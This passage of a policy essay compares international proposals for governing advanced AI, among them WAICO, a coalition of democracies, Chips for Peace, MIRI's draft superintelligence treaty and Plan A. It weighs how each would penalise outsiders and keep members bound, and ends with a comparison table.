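Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting spares British companies a disadvantage against competitors that face no such rules. But it means asking other countries to accept duties that Britain hasn't yet imposed on itself, and the European Community persuaded nobody when it made a similar conditional offer of a carbon tax.

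China has proposed a broader organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. It would have its headquarters in Shanghai and admit any sovereign state, whatever its values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. WAICO would focus on development and wider access to AI, whereas many Western-led bodies focus on rights and safety and admit countries that share their values.

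Guey and colleagues also give each body a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU AI Act scores five and WAICO scores one. As of June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had specified who would fund it or make its decisions.

An organization that asks so little can grow large without changing much, as the G7's Climate Club has. But if WAICO gave its members AI models or computing power without conditions, they would lose less by refusing to join a stricter agreement that required human review. China's plan lists safety and controllability among its principles, so WAICO could add oversight duties later, although countries that had joined for access to AI might resist them.

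### Coalitions of like-minded states

Amodei wants binding rules within countries and between them. Within each country, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Internationally, democracies would coordinate these rules and share chips and chipmaking equipment, but deny both technologies to adversaries. Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive to be outside" the coalition, which is also the purpose of Nordhaus's club.

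The threat is believable because the United States already restricts chip exports and has military reasons to continue. The coalition would also be easy to start because it would begin with the democracies most willing to join, then admit other countries that accept its standards.

Those standards may deter the countries whose membership matters most, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against state abuse of AI. A government that relies on mass surveillance to stay in power might prefer to do without the chips, just as some oil exporters in Bourany's model would rather face a tariff than a carbon tax.

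The coalition's aims can also conflict. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but also wants democracies to be able to contain and outcompete repressive governments that don't join. If members benefit from keeping a rival weak, that rival may doubt they would ever lift the restrictions, and so have little reason to change its behavior.

The essay's proposals for human control of deployed AI mainly concern weapons. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and governments could not use fully autonomous ones at home. The essay does not propose requiring lenders or hospitals to review AI decisions.

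*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), an article for the Toda Institute, objects that AI risks don't stop at a coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and outsiders alike. A closed coalition would also struggle to see what is happening in the countries it excludes, and those countries are less likely to accept rules they had no part in writing. Ryan contrasts such a coalition with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections cover rivals as well as friends.

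The point about inspection is strong when one hidden project could harm everyone, but it matters less for overseeing AI in use. For example, democracies that required human review of loan refusals would protect their own borrowers even if no other country joined.

Ryan proposes a United Nations process on verification and a broadly representative body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The proposal has no penalty for a country that refuses to accept that authority. One of Ryan's own examples illustrates the danger of such a refusal. A decade of negotiations collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

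The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar coalition in 2024 under the name Chips for Peace. The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting these efforts. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, an American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

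Sharing AI benefits among members can strengthen the penalty on outsiders, because they lose more by staying out. Suppose safety rules would cost a country $50 million a year and membership would bring it AI services worth $60 million. It would join if outsiders couldn't get the services, but not if members gave them away to everyone. O'Keefe particularly wants the benefits to reach countries that would otherwise miss out, so members would have to decide how much to share with countries whether or not they join.

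### Agreements led by the United States and China

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and ban the training of any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many, so the ban would cover new models as large as some that already existed in 2025.

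Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips.

The treaty limits what AI developers build. People could continue to use existing systems, and the treaty does not restrict how they use them. A bank could therefore let AI refuse loans without any human review and still comply.

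Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs strong penalties for outsiders. In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how members would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment and ban imports of their AI services. If any country still moved toward superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

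Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get help with their costs. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later. A member could withdraw, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then raced to build superintelligence. In terms of the stability test, these rules reduce what a member would gain by leaving.

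Denying chips to outsiders would hurt them more as their existing chips wore out. Better algorithms would weaken this penalty by reducing the number of chips needed, although the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way.

Whether members would attack another country's hardware depends on how much they fear superintelligence. Even a dangerous attack might seem worthwhile if they believed that one project could kill everyone. If they had doubts, a nuclear-armed outsider could reasonably expect them to hold back.

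The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Soviet Union's alliance with Britain and the United States against Nazi Germany. But all its examples are alliances that formed, so they can't show how often rivals fail to unite against a common threat. The team accepts that critics could reasonably call the threat from superintelligence unclear, though it expects the danger to become more obvious.

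The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions against North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as examples of how the world can deal with such countries. These examples are less reassuring than the team suggests, because North Korea got nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and the team itself thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

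In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a different plan, Plan A, in *AI 2040*. The report presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

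Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They find the existing chips, which the plan's authors think they could do for about 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move the chips to data centers that both sides can audit.
4. They raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same pace, then pause when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans.

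Other countries would eventually join as observers and get data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten considers this nice but unnecessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. If so, free-riding by outsiders is a minor problem, and the deal depends on whether the two leading countries would sign and keep it.

China might sign because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would have to give up its lead, so it would sign only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it valued winning. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes a wise American government, though its portrayal of China is meant to be realistic.

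Gan designed the model of AI pauses partly to test Plan A. In the main example, inspection costs limit a pause to 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years. If each country also did safety research that the other could verify, cooperation would be worth more and secret racing less tempting, but the limit would rise only to 25.5 months.

A closer race makes the problem worse. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries wouldn't pay for that much, so they wouldn't agree to pause.

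Gan's example assumes that a secret program would advance as fast as the country's open program could. Plan A expects inspectors to leave a cheating country with only about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that it would then need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's model assumes that research doubles in speed when computing power quadruples, so 1.5 percent of the chips would allow research at about an eighth of full speed, apart from anything the program learned from others. The five-year pause therefore looks more plausible if inspectors can find nearly all the chips and detect secret work on the ones they monitor.

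Politics could end the deal sooner. Astral Codex Ten calls the deal's collapse the biggest risk of developing AI too slowly. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk. The White House said in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

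### Restraints that might need no penalty

Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that some restraints may benefit whoever adopts them. Under a pause, each country gives up an advantage in the hope that its rivals are doing the same. But an army has its own reason to require a person to authorize lethal force, because weapons that escalate a conflict on their own endanger the army that uses them. Amir makes the same argument for emergency communication lines between major powers. Middle powers such as Australia could help by drafting rules that rivals would be reluctant to propose to each other.

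In the running example, this is like a private benefit of more than $3 million a year, which would lead every deployer to review even without an agreement. Some military decisions may fit that description and others may not. No government wants an AI system to start a nuclear war by mistake, but a ship's crew under attack by a swarm of drones might lose the ship if a person had to approve every shot. Amodei accepts that there is a legitimate case for fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries.

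An emergency line doesn't quite fit Amir's description either, because it works only if the rival answers. Setting one up is a coordination problem, but once it exists, neither side would gain much by cutting it off.

The United States and China recently reached an understanding of this kind. AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The lack of a penalty may not matter for a decision to launch a major attack, since both countries have their own reasons to keep people in charge. It matters more for split-second decisions in battle,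 where removing people could bring an advantage and the other side might not be able to detect the change.

One test of such a restraint is whether a party would keep it after its main rival dropped it. A hospital that feared lawsuits over missed brain bleeds probably would, but a lender losing customers to faster rivals probably wouldn't.

### The proposals compared

No proposal in the table both requires deployers to review AI decisions and penalizes outsiders that don't. The plans to control AI development have the strongest penalties.

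| Proposal | Who must join | What members give up | What outsiders gain | Penalty on outsiders, and who imposes it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Leading AI developers | Models they judge too risky | Faster, cheaper development | None | Already in use |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Not yet specified | Little until there are duties | None proposed | 2027 at the earliest |
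| WAICO | Any willing state | Very little so far | Very little | None proposed | No date in the June 2026 study |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies first | Untested releases, chip sales to adversaries | Freedom from tests and limits on surveillance | Loss of chips, imposed by members | When the first members agree |
| Chips for Peace | The US and its allies | Unregulated advanced AI | Freedom from safety rules | Loss of chips, imposed by members | No fixed date |
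| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China, then nearly all states | Training of large new models | A chance to overtake members | Import bans, loss of chips, and attacks on hardware as a last resort, imposed by members | In stages, once the US and China agree |
| Plan A | The US and China | Secrecy and the freedom to race | Little without chips | Loss of chips, imposed by both countries | 2029 in the scenario |
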